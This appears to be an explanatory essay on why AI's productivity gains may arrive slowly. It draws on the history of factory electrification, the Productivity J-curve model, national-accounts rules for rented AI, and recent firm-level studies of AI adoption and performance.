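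Some firms wanted to change but needed products or services that others didn't yet sell. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought electricity for 57 percent of it. In North Carolina, a hydroelectric plant made factories more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to hold a motor. Several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products by 1904, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

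In 1996, Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein gave the name "co-invention" to the inventions that users make so that a new technology works for them. They studied how large companies adopted systems that link desktop computers to central servers. A supplier can design a computer once and sell it to everyone, but each firm has to work out who will enter the data, who may see it and which old forms to abolish. A fall in the price of the computer doesn't make this work cheaper.

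Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe research on American hospitals that introduced electronic medical records. Large hospitals and those in cities with many health IT workers cut their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had much higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. All of these hospitals had adopted electronic records, so the difference probably came from the skills available to adapt them.

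Training and trial and error take time. The first users don't know which arrangement will work, and they pay for failed attempts. Some suppliers helped spread the lessons. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to provide engineers for free.

Later adopters can copy arrangements that have already worked elsewhere. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories were more electrified than America's by 1930, partly because small motors reached workshops that had no steam engines to replace. David and Wright conclude that a technology may spread much faster in follower countries than in the leader. But British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, so copying the technology quickly didn't bring gains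 on the American scale.

**Managers who would lose power.** An insurer could use better prediction to price risks or to reduce them, for example with sensors that detect a leak before it floods a house. In a 2023 conversation summarised by UX Magazine (2026), Avi Goldfarb points out that underwriters, who assess and price risks, have traditionally been the most powerful group in insurance companies. Better pricing preserves their position, but reducing risks makes the company depend more on marketing, service design and repairs, so underwriters may resist that change even if executives want it. Goldfarb suspects that some large firms run dozens of small AI projects to avoid a larger reorganisation. The insurance example explains how resistance could arise, but not how much delay it causes.

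**Rules and liability.** Where mistakes can hurt people, someone has to be responsible for them, and regulators often want to see results before they relax supervision. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit and relaxes supervision in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If 20 patients a week use the system, the first two stages take 25 weeks. A better model wouldn't shorten them, because their length depends on the number of patients.

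A firm may do better to postpone a project that is already profitable if the price of the equipment is falling. Suppose a warehouse could install an AI system for a one-off price of $100,000 and save $25,000 a year from then on. If its cost of capital is 10 percent a year, those savings are worth $250,000 today, so installing the system now brings a net gain of $150,000. If the price of the system falls by 30 percent a year, waiting one year cuts it to $70,000 and raises the net gain to about $164,000 in today's money.

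| When the warehouse installs the system | Price at that time | Net gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| In one year | $70,000 | about $163,600 |
| In two years | $49,000 | about $166,100 |
| In three years | $34,300 | about $162,100 |

Each year the warehouse waits, it loses $25,000 in savings, but it earns 10 percent on the money it hasn't spent and pays 30 percent less for the system. It should therefore wait until 40 percent of the current price is less than $25,000, which happens when the price falls below $62,500. That 40 percent is the user cost of capital again, without the part for wear.

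In this example, the warehouse gains only about $16,000 by waiting. If using the system now would teach its staff something worth more than that, it should start now. David and Wright say that adoption of electricity gained real momentum only after its price fell substantially between 1914 and 1917. This is consistent with factories choosing to wait, but they would have behaved the same way if they had simply found electricity too expensive.

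### Which of these apply to software delivered over the internet?

A firm that subscribes to an AI service doesn't need a new building, a power line or much capital. Durable old equipment and missing supplies should therefore delay adoption less than they did in the cotton mills, although old databases and software can be as expensive to replace as old machines. The firm also has little reason to wait for the price to fall, because it will get the lower price as soon as the supplier offers one.

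A firm may have a reason to wait before redesigning its work around AI. Suppose a redesign costs $50,000 and saves $40,000 a year, but a better model makes it obsolete after one year. The firm loses $10,000. Fast progress in AI can therefore delay reorganisation even while it speeds up the purchase of subscriptions.

Firms still need co-invention when software arrives online. Agrawal and colleagues reinterpret a study of how 86,879 American workplaces used the internet in 2000. Workplaces in large cities were somewhat less likely than others to use email and web browsing, which need little expertise and help most where people are far apart. They were more likely to use complex systems, such as software that manages a firm's resources or its dealings with customers. The internet was available both inside and outside large cities, but people who could make the complex systems work were easier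 to find in the cities.

Some technologies need almost no co-invention. Feigenbaum and Gross cite hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly wherever it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors could use without much change to their practice. They argue that AI has spread relatively quickly in detecting payment fraud and recommending products for the same reason, and more slowly in drug discovery, where it affects many other tasks. Staff training, managers' interests and liability rules remain obstacles however the software is delivered.

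### Is the electricity story overdrawn?

Some critics say that computers improved so much faster than electric motors that the two histories can't be compared. Electric motors took 25 years to go from 0.5 to 38 percent of the power driving factory machines, while computers took 18 years to cover the same range as a share of the services of business equipment. David replies that the figure for computers, unlike the one for motors, counts improvements in quality. He prefers to compare computers with the motors that drove individual tools and machines. Those motors' share of factory power grew by about 26 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly as fast as the share of computers did later. He has a point about quality, but the agreement is less impressive because he chose a different measure of electrification after the first one didn't match.

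Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour delay as the explanation for disappointing productivity, but they also review the alternatives. The economist Robert Gordon holds that the gains from 1995 to 2004 were a one-off interruption to a long decline in productivity growth. Another possibility is that firms use new technology mainly to take business from one another, in which case productivity would stay low even after every firm had reorganised. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and trading financial assets, where one firm's gain is partly another's loss.

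The claim that gains are only delayed is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat each disappointing year as an early one. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned in 1997 that the transition to computers might go on indefinitely, with new growing pains replacing old ones. David and Wright accept part of this criticism. They argue that the history of electricity is a good reason not to give up on a new technology too early, but not proof that a surge in productivity must follow.

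## Why can measured productivity fall before it rises?

Reorganising a firm takes time and money for years before it brings returns. Official statistics count that time and money as costs but mostly leave out what this investment produces, so a firm in the middle of a reorganisation looks less productive than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this effect across a whole economy. After a general purpose technology arrives, measured productivity first falls or slows and then rises past its starting point, tracing a rough J on a graph. During the rise, the statistics overstate the gain.

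### Ten workers stop making goods

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the work, trying out new procedures and training everyone else. The other 90 make 90 units a year, so measured output per worker falls 10 percent. Then all 100 return to production and make 115 units a year with the new procedures, which puts measured productivity 15 percent above where it started.

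The national accounts (the statistics behind GDP) would have counted a warehouse as output if the ten workers had spent those years building one. If their redesign is worth the 30 units of work it took, the firm produced 100 units in each of the three years, 90 of goods and 10 of redesign, and its productivity did not fall.

The 15 percent gain is too high for a similar reason. The new way of working is capital and, like a machine, has a user cost, say 6 units a year on the 30 the firm invested. Subtracting those 6 units from the 115 leaves 109, compared with the original 100, so true TFP is up by about 9 percent. If output had risen only to 106 units, measured productivity would have risen by 6 percent while true TFP stayed the same.

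### Two corrections to the growth figures

Economists normally calculate TFP growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of each measured input, weighted by that input's share of income. Unmeasured intangible capital is missing from this sum twice, once when workers produce it and again when firms use it. In an earlier draft of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put both omissions into one equation, which rearranges to

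true TFP growth = measured TFP growth + (I/Y) × g(I) − (R/Y) × g(K)

Here I is the year's unmeasured investment, such as the redesign work, and Y is measured output. K is the stock of unmeasured capital, R is the income that stock earns in a year, and g( ) is the growth rate of whatever is in the brackets. The investment term adds back unmeasured output, and the capital term subtracts growth that came from an unmeasured input.

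Unmeasured investment's share of output multiplied by its growth rate equals the year's increase in that investment divided by output. If unmeasured investment rises from 20 to 30 in an economy with an output of 1,000, the investment term is 10/1,000, or 1 percentage point. A constant flow of unmeasured investment therefore doesn't distort growth, however large it is.

Suppose unmeasured investment in that economy has long been 20 a year, then rises by 10 a year for four years and stays at 60. This unmeasured capital loses 10 percent of its value each year and must also earn a 10 percent return, so its yearly income is 20 percent of the stock. If measured output stays near 1,000, the two terms are as follows, in percentage points.

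| Year | Unmeasured investment | Unmeasured capital at the start of the year | Investment term | Capital term | Error in official TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 200 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 too low |
| 2 | 40 | 210 | +1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 too low |
| 3 | 50 | 229 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 too low |
| 4 | 60 | 256 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 too low |
| 5 | 60 | 290 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 too high |
| 6 | 60 | 321 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 too high |

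The investment term dominates early because spending can rise by half in a single year, as it does in year 1, while the stock contains many years of spending and barely moves at first. Once spending levels off, the investment term disappears, but the stock keeps growing towards its new level of 600 for another twenty years or more. When the stock stops growing, official growth is accurate again, although firms still own the capital and spend 60 a year renewing it.

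### Inferring unseen assets from share prices

Company accounts don't record what trained staff and good procedures are worth, but investors pay for them when they buy shares. Suppose a company owns buildings and machines worth $100 million and investors value the company at $150 million. If they are right and the company has no other advantage, the extra $50 million is the value of these unrecorded assets. Economists call the ratio of the company's market value to the value of its buildings and machines, here 1.5, Tobin's Q.

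Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this reasoning to American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. In the 2018 draft, each dollar of balance-sheet assets was associated with about $1 of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) spending was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on the controls. They interpreted the excess over $1 as the value of unmeasured assets that companies build alongside R&D, together with the cost of putting new capital to use. Correcting for it left total factor productivity growth almost unchanged, because R&D spending had been steady for decades and the unmeasured output and unmeasured capital input roughly cancelled.

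"The Productivity J-Curve" had no comparable company data for software and computers, so it uses a 2002 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. Its main calculation assumes $10, which implies $9 of unseen assets for every dollar of software or hardware, and applies this ratio to the national investment figures.

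In the published version, counting these assets puts US TFP 15.9 percent above its official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 draft put it 22 percent above. The draft also counted R&D, but that made little difference to the estimate.

Most of the gap in the draft came from software. Firms had increased their software investment so fast since the 1990s that official TFP growth was still 0.86 percentage points a year too low at the end of 2016. Computer hardware was at a later stage. Investment in it had slowed, which by itself made official growth about 0.2 points too high. An economy can therefore be on several J-curves at once, and the software curve had not turned upward after more than twenty years.

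The size of these corrections depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. The 2002 estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from about $4 to about $20. If the ratio were $5 instead of $10, each dollar of software would come with $4 of unseen assets instead of $9, and the software gap in the draft would shrink from about 18 percent to about 8 percent.

Correcting for unseen investment doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. In the draft's corrected series, it fell by more, from 2.53 percent to 0.85 percent, because unseen investment had lowered measured growth more in the earlier period than in the later one. The corrected figures assume that a dollar of computers came with the same amount of unseen investment throughout.

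Brynjolfsson and colleagues made only a rough calculation for AI. American GDP grew about 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, and 0.55 percent of 2017 GDP was about $107 billion. Companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. If each of those dollars came with between $2.70 and $4.10 of unmeasured investment, AI could account for the whole shortfall in 2017.

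That comparison overstates AI's effect, because in the equation growth falls short by the increase in unseen investment, not by its total. Measured AI investment had grown fourfold in three years, or about 60 percent a year. If unseen investment grew at the same rate, a total of $107 billion in 2017 would have been only about $40 billion more than the year before, or 0.2 percent of GDP. The effect of AI on the statistics was thus small in 2017 but growing, and the draft concludes that it had only just become large enough to notice.

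### What else a share price contains

A high share price can also reflect monopoly profits, which the model leaves out by assuming that firms compete. Suppose a software company has $10 million of recorded software and a market value $90 million above that. If $40 million of the surplus comes from profits investors expect it to earn from customers who can't easily leave, the unseen assets are worth $50 million. The method counts all $90 million, overstating them by 80 percent.

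Investors can also be too optimistic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the R&D ratio separately for each year, it rose and fell with the overall stock market. A company's trained staff and working habits don't lose half their value in a crash and regain it two years later. Using the method on AI companies while their shares are expensive would count investors' optimism as organisational capital.

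Good management can also distort this ratio, as it did the comparisons of firms that adopt several practices at once, because the value attributed to computers may include the value of a firm's managers.

These objections affect the size of the correction more than its direction. As long as some unseen investment accompanies the new technology, official growth is too low while that investment grows faster than the stock it adds to, and too high afterwards, whatever the exact ratio. The 15.9 percent figure is therefore much less certain than the general shape of the curve.

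### What would count against a J-curve?

The J-curve, like other claims of delay, can be used to excuse any disappointing year. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which presents a method for scoring what companies could gain from AI, responds to doubts about the return on AI with "it is there, but delayed". The method assumes this delay, with costs incurred in the first 12 to 18 months and gains arriving over 24 to 42 months. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) likewise treats weak results from AI-assisted programming as the bottom of a J-curve. A J-curve forecast can be proved wrong only if it includes dates for the expected gains.

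Syverson wrote in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, that persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect, even if AI were widely used. He and his co-authors had found that earlier technologies could depress productivity statistics for well over a decade. He is right, but growth would also be slow if a technology never paid off, so evidence for the model has to come from its other predictions.

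The J-curve can fully explain a fall in measured productivity only if firms' unmeasured investment is large enough. The firm in the example lost 10 percent of its measured output because a tenth of its staff were busy with the redesign. Payroll records or surveys could show how many hours firms spend on training and new procedures. If measured productivity fell by 10 percent at a firm that put only 2 percent of its hours into such work, the J-curve would explain about a fifth of the fall.

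The model also implies that firms that spent most on redesign should later see larger productivity gains than firms that bought the same AI and changed nothing. If the two groups were still equally productive years after the redesign was finished, the spending would have been a mistake that created no asset. For a whole economy, measured growth should speed up once redesign spending levels off. If it did not, the missing gains could no longer be explained by saying it was too early to see them.

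In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a test. If investment in a technology isn't accompanied by substantial intangible assets, it isn't a general purpose technology at that moment. The J-curve then couldn't be used to explain that technology's low measured productivity. But a failed test wouldn't count against the theory, because it would only move the technology to another category.

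An upturn is also hard to interpret. US labour productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson saw the country moving into the "harvest phase" of the curve. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the faster growth mainly to firms shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. Syverson thinks it is too early to say with much precision where the economy is on the curve.

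In the model, the harvest begins when unmeasured investment grows more slowly than the stock it has built up. Spending on AI infrastructure was still rising very quickly in 2025, which would suggest that the dip was deepening. But that spending comes from the cloud and AI companies that build data centres, and nobody has measured whether their customers' spending on redesigning their operations has levelled off. If the harvest has begun, some of the recent productivity growth is the return on earlier investment, and true TFP is growing more slowly than the official figure.

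### When the loss is real

In the example, customers got 90 units a year for three years instead of the usual 100, and that loss was real even if the dip in measured productivity is called a measurement error. According to the J-curve explanation, the firm exchanged the missing units for an asset of equal value, but this is true only if the redesign works. If it fails and the firm goes back to making 100 units in the old way, measured productivity was right and the figure corrected to include the asset was wrong. In the second year, a statistician can't know whether the redesign will work.

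The 90 workers who stay in production may also make less than 90 units, because they are learning new procedures and machines stand idle while other workers move them. Suppose they make 84. With the 10 units of redesign, total output is 94, so the firm's true productivity is down by 6 percent. Economists call the missing 6 units adjustment costs. The model counts them as part of the price of the new capital, and they are part of the surplus when investors value a company above its recorded assets.

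For a firm that succeeds, lost output can reasonably be seen as an investment, since the firm couldn't have got its new arrangement without the disruption. Output lost through bad planning isn't an investment, but the statistics show the same fall in both cases. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites Census Bureau data showing production disruptions in factories that had recently adopted AI.

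### AI as a running cost

The J-curve theory is about training and reorganisation, but AI adds another measurement problem because most firms rent it. When an insurer buys software to keep, the national accounts record an investment, whereas they treat most rented computing as a running cost, like electricity.

An industry's contribution to GDP is its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from others and uses up. Suppose the insurer sells policies worth 100 and buys supplies worth 30, so its value added is 70. It uses its own software, which costs 5 a year. If it switches to renting the same software through the cloud for 5 a year, its value added falls to 65, and its measured labour productivity drops by 7 percent although its staff do the same work.

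The supplier's value added rises by 5, so GDP barely changes. The error distorts comparisons between industries, making those that use AI look less productive than they are and those that sell it look more productive. The insurer's TFP falls less than its labour productivity because the accounts omit the rented software from its inputs as well as omitting the cost from value added. Bontadini and colleagues still expect TFP in the industries that use AI to look too low while those industries' cloud spending is growing fast.

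Renting computing power can also make measured GDP too low. Suppose the insurer pays $2 million for cloud computing to adapt a model to its own past claims, and expects to use the result for several years. The adapted model is a lasting asset, and Bontadini and colleagues argue that the accounts should record it as one. If statisticians book the $2 million only as a running cost, GDP leaves out the production of that asset, as in the J-curve.

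The United Nations (2025) has revised the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, for the first time since 2008. A draft of its new chapter on these questions, *Digitalisation*, treats cloud services as a running cost, with some exceptions. The UN's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposes adding AI computing services to the wording on cloud computing. The table applies the rules to the insurer.

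| What the insurer pays for | How the accounts treat it |
|---|---|
| Access to a model, paid for by use | Running cost |
| A software licence for more than a year, even if the software runs in the cloud | The insurer's asset |
| A one-year software licence that renews automatically | The insurer's asset, for practical reasons |
| A long contract for a server of its own in the supplier's data centre, if the insurer bears the operating risk | The insurer's asset, under a financial lease |
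| Collecting and organising data that it will use in its work for years | The insurer's asset, valued at what it cost to produce |
| Staff time spent redesigning how it handles claims | Running cost |

The exceptions do not cover most of the AI that firms buy. According to IMF guidance, cloud services are typically billed by usage, and Bontadini and colleagues point out that pay-per-use access to models is the fastest-growing part of AI-related cloud spending. The rules cover complementary investments better because they treat data as an asset, but they still exclude training and redesign, the main focus of the J-curve.

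Spending on the same software can also change category when the contract terms change. An insurer that moves from a two-year licence to monthly payments would seem to stop investing, although its staff still use the same program. The draft chapter acknowledges that the shift to cloud services makes it harder to analyse TFP growth, and suggests that statistical offices publish more detail on which industries buy these services. With those figures, researchers could reassign the spending to the industries that use the capital and recalculate their productivity.

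## What do studies of firms show so far?

Studies of single tasks have found large gains from generative AI. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that a 2023 draft by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a 14 percent productivity gain among customer-support agents at a large software firm, with less experienced agents gaining most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, although a study of experienced open-source developers found a 19 percent slowdown. Studies of whole firms have mostly found much smaller gains, and sometimes early losses like those the J-curve predicts.

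### Factories before ChatGPT

The most detailed study of whole businesses covers American factories before generative AI. McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory 2021 survey of plant managers, and analysed about 28,500 plants. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021, using a separate survey of AI use in 2017. AI here means systems such as cameras that spot faulty products or software that learns to predict when machines will break down. In 2021 only about 23 percent of plants used any AI, and it covered about 8 percent of production.

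The researchers combined each respondent's answers into an index of AI use. The table shows how much lower productivity was when a plant or firm scored one standard deviation higher on the index, estimated by three methods.

| What the method compares | Years | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI | 2021 | −1.33% |
| Plants that did and didn't report a lack of AI expertise (instrumental variable) | 2021 | −44% |
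| Each firm with its own past | 2012 to 2017 | −1.9% |

The comparison of similar plants depends heavily on the adjustments. Plants with more AI produced about 10 percent more value added than others, but mainly because they were larger and in different industries. Adjusting for size, industry and energy use removed almost all of the difference. After further adjustment for management, staff education, plant age and equipment, plants with more AI had 1.33 percent lower TFP. That estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the true difference could be close to zero.

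Adjustments can't account for every difference between plants, so economists look for an instrument, something that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. As their instrument, McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what had prevented or delayed AI use. About 12 percent named a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers didn't name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index and had about 6 percent lower labour productivity.

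The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use. Since the difference is about a twelfth of a standard deviation, the method multiplies the gap by 12. This gives 77 percent on the study's logarithmic scale, or a fall of 54 percent in ordinary terms. After adjusting for equipment, the same method gives the 44 percent fall in TFP, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 65 percent.

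The 44 percent loss applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3 percent of plants in the sample that used more AI because they had the expertise. Compared with the average plant, they were less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters and less likely to keep much of their information in digital form. AI systems learn from a plant's data, so these plants had particular reason to struggle. Firms that would have bought AI anyway, and hired experts if they needed them, don't affect the estimate.

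The instrument is also open to doubt. Managers who had never seriously considered AI had no reason to complain about missing expertise, so they are grouped with managers who had the expertise. If the managers who knew what they lacked also ran better plants, the other plants would look less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. Multiplying by 12 magnifies any such error. If better management explained one percentage point of the gap, the estimated fall in labour productivity would shrink from 54 to 48 percent.

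McElheran and colleagues tested for this in two groups, job shops (which make small, varied orders) and single-plant firms, where the answer about expertise didn't predict AI use. If the answer were linked to productivity other than through AI, the gap should appear in these groups too. They found gaps of only about 2 percent and 1 percent. This supports the instrument only weakly, because both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6 percent.

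The estimates that compare each firm with its own past assume that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012. Firms that had adopted more AI by 2017 lost 1.9 percent of TFP and 2.6 percent of sales. McElheran and colleagues note that errors in measuring AI use push these estimates towards zero, so the true losses may be larger. A loss of around 2 percent is still a better guide to the typical early adopter than 44 percent.

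### What AI disrupted

In the measurement version of the J-curve, an early loss is mostly unmeasured investment. McElheran and colleagues instead think the factories they studied mainly suffered real disruption, and looked for direct signs of it. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use increased a plant's stock of half-finished goods by $2.9 million and its number of robots by about half, and cut its workforce by about 43 percent. These estimates apply to the same marginal plants and depend on the same doubtful instrument, so their direction is more credible than their size.

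Half-finished goods can pile up when AI speeds up one stage of production and the next stage can't keep up. Managers may also hold extra stock until they trust the new system. Many American factories had spent years cutting such stock under lean production, a Toyota method that uses low inventories to expose problems quickly.

Older plants account for most of the loss. In the instrumental-variable estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered TFP by about 68 percent at plants more than 25 years old, while younger plants show no clear change. The older plants also dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets.

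Such practices help a plant use what its workers know. McElheran and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used these notes to change how the line ran. A plant that installs a system to monitor the line automatically may abandon the whiteboards and lose knowledge that the system doesn't have.

McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices lowered TFP at older plants by about 32 percent, and conclude that this explains about half of the 68 percent loss. But percentage losses can't simply be added. A plant that loses 32 percent and then 52 percent of what remains has lost about 68 percent. On a logarithmic scale, where losses do add up, dropping the practices explains about a third of the loss.

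Multi-plant firms may have recovered some of the loss at plants that didn't use AI. The researchers estimate that labour productivity was about 40 percent higher at such plants when they belonged to a firm that used AI in other plants. They suggest that plants share what an AI system learns. This estimate also depends on the answers about expertise, which here come from the firm's other plants.

### Did the factories recover?

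The researchers followed the firms that survived from 2017 to 2021. Each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8 percentage points more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5 points more in sales and 0.3 points more in sales per worker. The extra growth in sales per worker was larger at younger firms, at about 1.1 points for a five-year-old firm and 0.3 points for a 25-year-old one by the study's formula.

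These figures fit a J-curve, but they don't show that the average firm had made up its loss. An extra 0.3 percent in sales per worker is small compared with an earlier fall of about 2 percent in TFP, though the two measures differ. Firms that closed before 2021 are missing from the comparison, which probably makes the later growth look better than it was. The researchers don't know when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted.

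Firms that emphasised new products and new markets lost less at the start, while those that competed on low cost did no better than others. A firm with growing sales can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more units. It may also have less reason to defend its old way of working.

These findings are about AI that factories had to fit into physical production, so an office that subscribes to a chatbot could lose much less. But an office can also lose useful habits, for example if junior staff stop asking experienced colleagues for help.

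### What holds firms back

In the 2021 survey, 43 percent of plant managers said that cost had prevented or delayed AI use, and 28 percent saw no application for it in their business. Only 9 percent cited employees' attitudes, and about 1 percent cited uncertainty about regulations or standards.

Cost matters less for software that firms rent. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025. Executives at firms that hadn't invested in AI mainly cited immature technology or uncertainty about its abilities, untrained staff, and privacy concerns. Cheaper subscriptions would do little to address these problems.

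The answers may understate some obstacles. An executive who sees no use for AI may work in a firm where nobody has had time to look for one. A manager may also not consider the cost of redesigning work until the firm has bought the software.

### How many firms use AI, and how much?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. The most common use, at 41 percent of firms, was producing text with language models. In Britain, where the researchers had asked the same question early in 2025, the share using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year.

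The US Census Bureau's figure for the same three months is far lower. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18 percent of American firms used AI in a business function. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how a survey words its question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to TechInformed, about 10 percent of firms reported using AI under the old question just before the change. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to nearly double within weeks, but most of that jump came from the new wording. The Federal Reserve also suspects that some respondents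 don't know what their colleagues use, and that some want to appear up to date.

Bonney and colleagues found that many firms that use AI limit it to three or fewer tasks. Two thirds of firms that use AI use it to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent report reducing employment because of it. Workers sometimes use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it, and some firms have adopted it without their workers using it. Firms that had integrated AI more broadly performed better, though good management could explain both the broader use and the better performance.

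Spending is also low. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $21 a month, and the median small firm expected to spend $357. More than half of the money went to subscriptions, services and training. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28 percent didn't use it at all.

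### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee. The average productivity gain from AI was 0.29 percent over the whole period.

The executives chose among five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. A "small" gain meant anything up to 5 percent, and the researchers counted it as 2.5 percent. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent may well have reported no change. The survey is therefore good evidence that large gains were rare, but weaker evidence that small gains were rare.

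The same executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and slightly reduce the number of employees. Americans expected a productivity gain of 2.3 percent, and Germans and Australians 0.9 percent. But 60 percent of executives expected no effect on productivity.

Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives in these panels have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But forecasting a new technology over three years is harder than forecasting ordinary business over one, and executives who barely use AI may not know what it could do for their firm.

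Baslandze and colleagues estimated productivity differently. They asked how much AI had changed a firm's revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If AI raised revenue by 1 percent and lowered employment by half a percent, revenue per employee rose by about 1.5 percent. By this measure, AI raised productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025, and executives' forecasts for 2026 imply a further 1.8 percent. Only about 15 percent of the expected gain comes from extra capital per worker, because most firms rent their AI.

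The gains were larger in firms that invested in AI to improve their products or reach more customers. Investing in AI to cut labour costs was not associated with higher productivity.

When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, executives reported larger gains for 2025, about 2.1 percent at large firms and 1.7 percent at small ones. The researchers think the difference reflects a delay, since staff may work faster months before the firm earns more. They point out that the gains reported for 2025 are close to those implied by the executives' revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. But the executives may have been too optimistic on both questions. Neither survey compares firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, so every figure depends on how well executives can judge what would have happened without it.

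### Profits at large firms

Company accounts don't rely on executives' opinions, but researchers who use them need another way to find out which firms use AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the annual reports that America's largest listed companies filed for 2016 to 2025. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI and had a language model score each firm from 1, for no use of AI, to 5, for AI deep in the firm's operations. In 2025, 21 percent of the firms scored 4 or 5.

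Across all firms, net profit margins (profit as a share of sales) were about 6 percentage points higher at firms with a score of 5 than at firms that didn't use AI. This estimate compares each firm with its own past and adjusts for changes that affected all firms. Firms at earlier stages had margins 1 to 3 points lower. Yu and colleagues describe the pattern as a J-curve.

The dip appears only outside the technology sector, and it loses statistical significance when the researchers compare firms with others in the same broad sector and year. The 12.6-point gain for deep users outside technology comes from very few firms. The researchers call all these results correlations. A profitable firm can afford more AI, so AI use may not have caused the gain.

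A firm got the top score of 5 only if its report presented AI as central to its strategy and its financial performance. Firms that were making money from AI were therefore more likely to get that score, so some of the link between the score and profits comes from how the score was defined.

Yu and colleagues found no sign that AI raised revenue per employee. Among firms outside technology, those exploring AI or using it in a few products had about 4 percent less revenue per employee than before, and deep users had almost exactly as much as before. Profits can rise even when revenue per employee does not, for example if a firm charges higher prices or spends less on suppliers.

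Kikuchi studied 809 American financial institutions and found that return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell by 4.3 percentage points in banks that adopted generative AI. The fall was 5.2 points at smaller banks and 1.3 at the largest. But the study counts a bank as an adopter when its filings mention generative AI. A bank with falling profits might talk about AI to reassure investors, so the result is weak evidence that AI caused the fall.

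### One company's order to double output

He and colleagues followed a single company in much more detail. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The firm measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before adding it to the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers consider it an unusually favourable case.

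One study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month early in 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. Little changed when the order came. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more.

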